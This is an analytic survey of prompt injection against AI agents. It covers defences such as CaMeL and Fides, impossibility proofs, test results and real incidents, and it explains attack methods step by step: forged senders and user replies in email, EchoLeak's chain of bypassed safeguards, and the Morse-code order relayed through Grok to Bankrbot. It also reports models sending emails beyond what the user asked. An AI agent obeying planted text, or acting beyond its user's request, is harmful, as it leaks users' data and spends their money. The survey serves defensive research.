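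When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model extract information from the data. The planning model can also read the data directly, but from then on Fides treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks tools that require a trusted conversation.

Two basic rules provide most of the protection. The agent can take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it can send data through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read the data. The second rule limits what an injection can leak, though the injection can still influence the agent. Costa and colleagues prove that Fides can block direct transfers of secret data to places where an attacker can read it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker might infer from the order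 in which the agent calls its tools. They say that preventing such inferences too would mean banning almost any outward action once the agent had read something secret.

Their tests used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, but none succeeded against any of the designs once the rules were active. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each agent completed and the share of tasks in which the agent must read data before it can choose its next step.

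| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | Fides, with rules | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four types of task, the ordinary agent completes about 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while Fides completes 50%. Labels and hidden variables therefore recover only about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the rules. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better, but no model can complete a task that the rules forbid.

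### Giving up the general-purpose agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a principle that covers both systems. Once an agent has read untrusted content, it should be impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build agents like this:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer service bot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or to the password settings.
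- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no dangerous tools examines each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then get itself counted as an invoice, but can do little else.
- **Dual LLM.** This is Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model.
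- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation.** The software deletes text that the model no longer needs. If a customer asks for a car quote and slips in a demand for a discount, the software turns the request into a database search and removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Their patterns work by making agents unable to do arbitrary tasks. This helps a company that needs an agent for one job, but it helps much less with a general assistant like Maria's, which people buy to do many things nobody listed in advance.

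### False data in a permitted action

None of these designs ensures that the data in a permitted action is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another tool call, but it can rewrite the email that the boss receives. If Maria's assistant sends a client a summary of the week's correspondence, a stranger could insert a false delivery date or price without breaking any rule about who may receive what.

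Choi, Kim and colleagues developed a more systematic version of this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). Their attacker disguises untrusted data as trusted data, without giving the agent any instructions. A mail tool usually gives the model each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The attacker writes an email whose body contains punctuation that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, followed by a forged sender. The mail program correctly treats all of this as part of the body, but the model may read it as two emails, the second apparently from someone Maria trusts.

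Programmers protect databases by marking stray punctuation as ordinary text, but this is much less reliable with a language model, which may still read the punctuation as a boundary. In tests on six models, the forgery worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time with one common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time with data describing web pages. Against agents with advanced defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but planted data succeeded up to 50.0%.

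Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real products. They made browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click on things the attacker chose. They forged a comment from a project's maintainer to get coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to run harmful commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

How much CaMeL's labels would help depends on how the program identifies Alice's messages. If it compares the sender field the mail server supplied with Alice's address, a forged sender in the body has no effect. If it instead passes whole messages to the quarantined model to pick out the ones from Alice, the forgery can work. The model's answer then carries an untrusted label, and the developer's rules determine whether the agent may act on it.

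### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

If Maria asks her assistant to make the corrections a client has listed in an email, a planner that can't read the email can't write the steps. In AgentDojo, more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data in this way. Many of Fides's failures on banking tasks were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and an injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads.

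Some tasks need only a small piece of information. When Maria asks her assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if someone has requested one, the planner needs only a yes or no to continue. Fides can restrict a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a rule can allow the agent to act on it. That answer can't contain an instruction, although a stranger can still cause a false yes and an unwanted calendar entry.

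Agents that operate a screen are a harder case because they normally look at a new screenshot before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a login page or a cookie banner. A quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter chooses the branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

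Foerster and colleagues report that, with the defence in place, the strongest agents kept up to 57% of their performance on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 109 of the tasks without the defence. With it, the agent completed 62 of those (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require someone to tell which attempt succeeded, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed something. The undefended agents were also limited to 15 steps. Foerster and colleagues attribute a drop in Claude's overall score, from a published 58.1% to 37.7%, to this limit, so the loss compared with an unrestricted agent could be greater.

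The long program also gives attackers an opening. Most plans include a routine that closes cookie banners, so an attacker can put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reports a banner, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website, having followed the plan at every step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They ran the system without rules on data, partly because such rules are hard to write for clicks. A rule can limit who may receive an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen could do almost anything. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but versions of the attack beat both defences.

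### Rules that are too loose or too strict

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. O'Reilly recounts how researchers at the security firm Noma extracted customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Salesforce had a list of trusted web domains that its software could send data to. One had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The software then sent them the data because the domain was still on the list.

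Rules can also miss harm that no single action reveals. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so a developer can't easily require that an agent eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security agent, most about the order of steps. For each rule, they also wrote an unsafe plan that broke it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven plans, and their extension, which checks the whole plan before it runs, caught all seven. They chose the rules to show what CaMeL can't express, so the results don't show how often such plans arise in practice.

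Software can also make the opposite mistake and block what the user wanted. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay Alice but doesn't give an account number. The assistant has to look it up, so the payment depends on data from a tool, even though Maria chose the recipient. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that estimate how strongly outside text has influenced a proposed action and treat strong influence as a sign of attack. They built 24 cases in which the user had authorised the action, and changed only whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool.

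The action stayed the same, but the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, the score moved further than when the researchers changed the recipient to someone the user had not authorised. A guardrail called AttriGuard, tested on the same cases, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

CaMeL and Fides rely on labels and fixed rules, so these percentages don't apply to them. The underlying difficulty still does, because knowing where a value came from, which is what a label records, isn't enough to determine whether the user would approve of its use. In the Hale Street example, my imagined rule would stop the email even if the engineer's address were genuine. A looser rule that accepted any address found in the mailbox would also allow the attacker's. The developer can avoid choosing between these rules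 by trusting a better source, such as Maria's address book, or by asking her, if she has time to check.

### Who uses these designs

In an August 2026 SC Media article, a practitioner at the security company Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. This is one person's account, and developers could use parts of these designs without announcing it, so the article is better evidence that the complete designs haven't been adopted than that no parts of them have. The claim fits how researchers have worked with CaMeL, since Nikolaou and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both built on the research code that Google released.

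Companies might hesitate because of the completion figures. Most of the products on that list are coding agents, which spend much of their time reading files and error messages to decide what to do next, and a planner isolated from untrusted data can't do this.

Developers do offer cruder protections. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and the open-source agent OpenClaw can run its tools in isolated containers. Users have to switch both on, according to SC Media. Companies can also keep passwords in a separate program that adds them to the agent's requests, so the passwords are never given to the model. These measures limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but they don't stop it from misusing the access it needs for its work. A sandbox around Maria's assistant would still have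 to let it search her mailbox and send email.

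## Is it proven that injection can never be fully prevented?

Nobody has proved that prompt injection can never be fully prevented in AI agents in general. OpenAI's statement that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved is a forecast. The published proofs cover narrower claims, under conditions that a real agent may not meet. Some show that a particular design rules out a particular harm.

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "solved". The strictest meaning is complete prevention, where no planted text ever makes an agent serve an attacker. A weaker one is containment, where injections may still succeed but can't cause a harm the designer defined in advance, such as sending a contract to a stranger. The weakest is tolerable risk, where injections sometimes do harm, but rarely enough that the people responsible accept it, as banks accept some card fraud.

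Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, called injection an unsolved architectural problem in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He was talking about complete prevention. The headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers relied on Anthropic's test results, which are evidence about tolerable risk. Both could be right, because a risk can be tolerable without being fully prevented. OpenAI takes a position on each question. It concedes that even sophisticated defences can't offer deterministic guarantees, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*, but it is optimistic about reducing the risk over time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. CaMeL was designed for containment, although its paper's title includes the phrase "defeating prompt injections".

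An agent that never acts can't do what an attacker wants, so a proof that complete prevention is impossible has to require that the agent be useful in some way. This requirement differs a good deal between proofs.

### One email, two possible worlds

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the usual picture of injection as instructions hidden in data. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and what matters is whether the department head really approved the refund. A defence that stops the agent from relying on anything in the email will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

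They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. Each norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may flow, such as consent.

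Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from flows of information to actions. Whether Maria's assistant should send a contract depends on who asked, who will receive it, whose interests are at stake, what the assistant would send, and on whose authority. An attacker can make a wrong action look right by falsifying any of these. A forged quotation can make it seem that Maria asked, and an invented company policy can make the action seem authorized. The attacker can also influence the agent's judgement, perhaps by writing that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today. If that is true, confirming may well be in Maria's interest.

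Their theorem formalizes the argument using two states of the world that give the agent exactly the same observation when it decides whether to act. The observation is all the information the agent has at that point, verified or not, including its memory, the conversation so far and everything its tools have returned. The action is appropriate in one state, but in the other an attacker has forged the claim that makes it look appropriate.

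Let p be the probability that the agent acts after this observation. It must be the same in both states, because the agent has nothing that could tell them apart. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of them must be 50% or more.

In the Hale Street contract example, an email in Maria's inbox gives a new address for the structural engineer, and the assistant can't check whether the email is genuine. If the assistant acts on 90% of such emails, it carries out 90% of the attacks and blocks 10% of the legitimate requests. If it acts on only 10%, it carries out 10% of the attacks but blocks 90% of the legitimate requests.

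These are rates within each group, so the number of mistakes also depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose 1,000 such emails reach agents like Maria's, and 10 of them are forged. Acting 90% of the time will, on average, carry out 9 attacks and block 99 genuine requests. Always acting carries out all 10 attacks, and never acting blocks all 990 genuine requests. If a leaked contract does more than 99 times as much harm as a blocked request, never acting is the least harmful policy, and otherwise always acting is. Mixing the two can't do better, because the expected harm changes linearly with p.

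Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. The same tradeoff applies to CaMeL's interpreter when it reaches the line that sends the contract, and would apply to a human secretary who had only the email to judge by. Better training can't remove the tradeoff when the observations are identical. But the theorem alone doesn't show that an AI agent would handle such an email worse than a person would.

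### When the agent can check the claim

The theorem applies only when the two observations are identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm applies. Their corollary is that the tradeoff persists whichever way of checking the designer chooses, but they assume, rather than prove, that every available way leaves at least one such pair.

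Extra verification can remove particular pairs. The agent might check a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, compare a claim with outside records, or ask the user. Asking Maria about the engineer's new address helps if she can ring him on a number she already has. If she only reads the same email and clicks "approve", she is as uncertain as the assistant was, but is now responsible for any mistake.

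Some tasks have no such pair. If Maria asks only for a summary, and her rule is that the assistant sends nothing she didn't ask for in that task, no claim in an email could make it appropriate to send anything. The assistant can refuse any emailed request to send something without blocking anything legitimate.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. This is plausible, especially for agents that deal with strangers all day, but it is a prediction about how people will use agents. Designers can avoid some of these cases by giving agents narrower tasks or more ways to check the context.

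### Testing agents with false claims of permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how existing detectors and models handle claims like these. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails whose two versions differed by a single clause. In one pair, about a supplier contract, the first version claims that company rules have already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second says only that an automated reply would be fine.

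The researchers then tested whether two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with the false claim higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors got 0.43 and 0.59. But the detectors saw only the emails, and whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user has permitted. The test shows that looking for suspicious wording achieves little against an attacker who writes like a colleague, but it doesn't show that a detector with access to the user's request would fail too.

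In another test, agents received these emails along with a request that covered only reading, such as summarising legal correspondence. Llama 3.3 70B sent an email anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. SecAlign-70B, the version Meta trained to resist injection, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim made little difference, as both models often exceeded the user's request even without it.

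The most striking result came from attacks that improved with feedback. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only for something like a summary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails intended to make an assistant based on the same model send a reply. After each failure, a third model judged how the assistant had interpreted the email, and the attacker tried again. The attacker had three independent runs per scenario, with up to 15 emails in each run.

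This process eventually succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, while the original emails had succeeded in 0.67%. The search was often short, as the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails, sent unchanged to assistants based on other models, succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacker's most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The email looked like part of an ongoing thread, and below the sender's text was a reply in the user's name saying something like "my assistant handles these". Sonnet 4.6 recognised one email as an injection, but after the attacker added a forged reply, it described the permission as "explicitly stated" by the user. The forged senders that Choi and colleagues tested exploit the same weakness.

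Three features of the experiment limit what the 96.7% shows. It counted any sent email as a successful attack, so the harm could be as small as an unwanted acknowledgement. The researchers told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out one of the checks that can keep the theorem from applying. A forged quotation can also sometimes be detected, for example by searching Maria's sent folder for the message she supposedly wrote, but the assistant in the experiment had only a tool for sending. The experiment therefore shows that these models treated claims as true without good reason, which is a different failure from the unavoidable error in the theorem.

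Attacks that relied on persuasion alone did less well. When the attacker was forbidden to use fabricated quotations or claims of prior agreement, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2. It didn't reliably follow these restrictions, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this part of their work as qualitative.

Clear limits from the user prevented many mistakes. In 100 further scenarios, with no attacker, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked the assistant to do an internal job that it could do, such as creating a ticket, and to send the outsider a message that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Nobody tried to talk the assistant out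 of this rule, so the zeros don't show how well the rule would hold against an attacker.

Seeing normal requests first also helped, though the benefit varied more between models. In 300 scenarios, a user let a colleague ask the agent for a certain kind of work, and the colleague later asked for something outside that scope. Sonnet 4.6 complied with the out-of-scope request 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests and 7.0% when it had. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could use them to broaden what the agent thinks it may do.

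### Proofs about models and filters

The theorem about forged claims would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, instead try to prove that current models can't make that separation. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether Maria or a stranger wrote it. Later layers of the model add context, which may help it tell the two apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing which is which is

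½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are inside the model. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.99, the best possible guesser would still be wrong 0.5% of the time.

The error is zero only if there is no overlap. The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later layers, which matter more. Their standard of security is also very demanding. It requires the model's decisions about tools to have exactly the same probabilities for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, such as a text and its encoded version. A model could violate this by a tiny amount without ever obeying an injection. They argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model meets the standard across endless possible encodings, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean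 that a working attack exists. The result also doesn't apply to systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no filter that rewrites text before the model reads it can leave all safe inputs unchanged, make every input safe and be continuous all at once. Continuous means that similar inputs always produce similar rewrites. Suppose each input has a danger score, with scores below 10 counting as safe, and we move gradually from a safe input towards a dangerous one. The filter leaves the inputs at 9.9 and 9.99 unchanged. Since its rewrites can't suddenly jump, it also leaves the input at exactly 10 unchanged, and that input isn't safe.

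An input right at the threshold may be barely dangerous. Bhatt and colleagues show that clearly unsafe inputs also get through if the danger rises steeply enough compared with how fast the filter can respond. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that blocks suspicious emails, because blocking is a sudden jump. Bhatt and colleagues list such filters among the defences their result leaves open, along with training, changes to the model's design, output checks and human review.

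*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, which affects filters that block harmful prompts. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a faster filter that uses less computation does not, and it can't tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a model built to behave this way, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. It shows that such a filter can't protect every possible model, but not that it must fail on the models people use. The proof also concerns harmful prompts in general, and doesn't cover limits on the actions a hijacked agent can take.

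### Proofs that a design prevents a defined harm

A rule about actions can be much easier to enforce than a rule about text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and nothing else only if the rule is decidable, meaning that a program can always work out whether an output breaks it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but every filter for programs that would ever take some harmful action makes infinitely many mistakes, because that rule is undecidable.

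Mistakes could still be rare, because there are also infinitely many possible outputs, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may not be practical to build. They also warn that an agent which reads documents doesn't automatically meet the conditions of their theorem about harmful messages. That theorem assumes a reader that runs any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

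A monitor that watches the agent's actions can enforce some rules perfectly. It needs a list of forbidden actions, a view of every action, and the power to stop each one in time. It could enforce "Never email anyone outside the address book" for Maria's assistant, but not "Never send anything Maria would regret", because nobody can list those emails in advance. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) offers a similar proof that an agent that starts in a permitted state can never reach a forbidden one if the monitor checks every step against the rules. The proof assumes that the monitor receives a faithful account of what the agent intends, that the model can't alter the rules, and that no action bypasses the monitor.

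The last assumption can fail in small ways. Garby and colleagues found that when a program fails, CaMeL restarts it using ordinary code that its labels don't cover. Whether CaMeL blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. The proof for their own system also covers the code that calls the model. They prove, with a computer checking each step, that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in their language, including programs the model writes at run time, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted input.

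For a useful assistant, that standard can be too strict. If Maria wants hers to tell anyone who asks for a meeting when she is free, her private calendar has to affect what strangers see. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. An attacker who uses an injection to learn when Maria is free gains nothing new, because an ordinary meeting request would have gotten the same answer. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the agent is not secure, because the twin would never send it.

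In Dongol's main theorem, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text. No injection can then leak more than the twin would, as long as each injection triggers only one tool call and the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool later, after the agent has read an untrusted email and then a secret, an attacker could use the tool to leak the secret first.

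This is containment, and it makes the assistant much less useful. It can summarise Maria's mail but can't then reply to it. The proof doesn't account for this loss, because the twin loses the same tool, and Dongol notes that a monitor which blocks everything would also count as secure. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that do damage without leaking anything, such as deleting files, or agents in which the model chooses each step as it goes, which is how Maria's original assistant works.

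Since no theorem covers every useful agent, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for each rule that software can't enforce exactly, for a given kind of use and a given attacker. They also give a lower limit on the expected loss per use, which is the probability that an attacker is involved times the attacker's chance of success times the smallest loss a success would cause. If attackers are behind 1 in 10,000 uses, succeed 0.5% of the time and cause at least $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use. Tests can estimate the chance of success, but the other two numbers have to come from attacks on agents in real use.

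## How much harm has injection done to deployed agents?

Few losses from prompt injection have been confirmed. In the clearest theft, someone took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency in May 2026, most of which was returned. In the clearest software case, someone added an unwanted program to a coding tool, and about 4,000 downloads included it. The attacker probably gained access through prompt injection, but nobody has proved it.

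Most of what people cite as evidence of harm shows only that attacks are possible or that someone is interested in carrying them out, not that anyone lost anything. Much of it consists of demonstrations, in which researchers hijack a real product to show that they can. Some consists of attempts, in which strangers plant injections where an agent might read them.

### Demonstrations

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which Aim Security built in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. Copilot couldn't send email, so Aim had to get data out another way and faced a safeguard at almost every step.

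1. The attacker sends an employee an email with planted instructions. Microsoft had a detector for these, but Aim worded the email as a routine request to a human reader, and the detector let it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot gathers relevant material, including the attacker's email, and follows the instruction to put the most sensitive details into the address of a link.
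3. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. At this point the employee would still have had to click.
4. Aim replaced the link with an image, because the chat window loads images without a click.
5. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the service carried the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

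The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not show where the problem came from. In both step 5 and the Salesforce case, the software correctly enforced its list of trusted domains, but the list was wrong.

Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published. Customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began stripping such links and images from incoming mail, and reportedly gave companies an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

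A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this attack, too, as a case with no known victims.

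Planted text can also arrive in a bank transfer instead of an email. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on the assistant in a Dutch bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a customer account and wrote the injection in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a convincing phishing message inside the app. No customer lost money in the test. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection against such attacks, and their account of the test is the only one.

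Coding agents can do more damage because they run programs. Security researcher Adnan Khan describes one case in *Clinejection*. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, a popular open-source coding tool, set up an agent to sort the bug reports that users post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by posting a report, and the agent had permission to run commands.

Khan copied the project and posted a report to his copy. He wrote its title to look like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper program first. The agent installed the program in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that failed least often in the public competition. The results may differ because Cline's software pasted the title, labelled as a title, into the same message as the agent's instructions, whereas participants in the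 competition planted their text in outside content such as emails and code comments.

From there, Khan worked out how an attacker could reach Cline's users. The attacker's program would replace stored files that a separate nightly job reused to build new versions of Cline. That job held the passwords, called tokens, for publishing updates, which the attacker could use to send an update to millions of developers. Khan tested only the first step himself.

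In a related attack, Choi and colleagues hid a forged tool result, with no instruction, inside a proposed code change. The forged result made it appear that a coding agent had already reviewed the code, and the agent merged the change into the project without reading it.

### Attempts in the wild

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of injections. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage looked out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

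Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others tried to get their business recommended over competitors. Others tried to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several would have deleted every file on the user's machine if an agent had followed them, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Most of the malicious injections seemed to come from individuals experimenting or playing pranks, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

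The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The presence of an injection on a page also doesn't show that any agent read it. The figure therefore can't provide the probability that an attacker is involved in a given use, which Amer and colleagues' formula requires.

Google's search for stock phrases is also more likely to find crude injections. It will miss one written like an ordinary office note, as many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests were. Common Crawl also leaves out email, most social media and anything behind a login. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality soon, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them.

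Some attackers already use injection to try to get money from agents. *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* (SC Media, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two websites with text for AI agents hidden off the edge of the screen. One site offered a fake software library and told agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee, so there is no sign that an agent ever paid.

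Zscaler also built its own agent with a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a demonstration rather than harm to a deployed agent, although the headline about sites that "trick" agents blurs that distinction.

In early 2026, people also posted messages on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, telling agents to send cryptocurrency. Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* quotes several of these posts but doesn't report that anyone lost money to them.

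#### Hidden text in résumés

The largest count of attempts comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Its detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as white or tiny type, and then used a language model to assess whether the text was meant to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

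Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident, because the true rate could be on either side of 1%. They ran two detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked a sample of the results by hand. The main detector flagged 793, of which they estimate 683 were correctly flagged, and the second found 41 more. The total, 724, is lower than the number the main detector flagged. They also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but if 1% of the passed résumés did contain some, a sample of 100 would still include none of them more than a third of the time.

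In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only keywords, such as a list of skills, with no command to the model. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019 to fool ordinary keyword searches, before companies commonly used language models for screening. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400, contained an instruction.

The abstract's claim of a noticeable increase over the past one to two years is also misleading. In the data that go back furthest, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The estimated number of such résumés in one hireEZ product kept growing, but only because more people were applying. These figures count hidden text and don't measure how many applicants got an interview because of it.

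### Confirmed losses

The $200,000 theft involved two AI systems on the social network X, Bankrbot and xAI's chatbot Grok. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

The attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain-language order, addressed to Bankrbot, to transfer three billion tokens of a currency called DRB. Bankrbot treated the order as an instruction from the wallet's owner and carried it out. The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* quotes Bankr's developer as saying that 80% of the funds had been returned. The rest might go to the attacker as an informal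 reward for finding the flaw.

Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* places the attack somewhere between direct and indirect injection, since the attacker spoke to Grok openly. But the injection was indirect for Bankrbot, which read a post that a stranger had in effect dictated. Much like Hardy's compiler, Bankrbot used authority that the stranger didn't have, in this case over a wallet.

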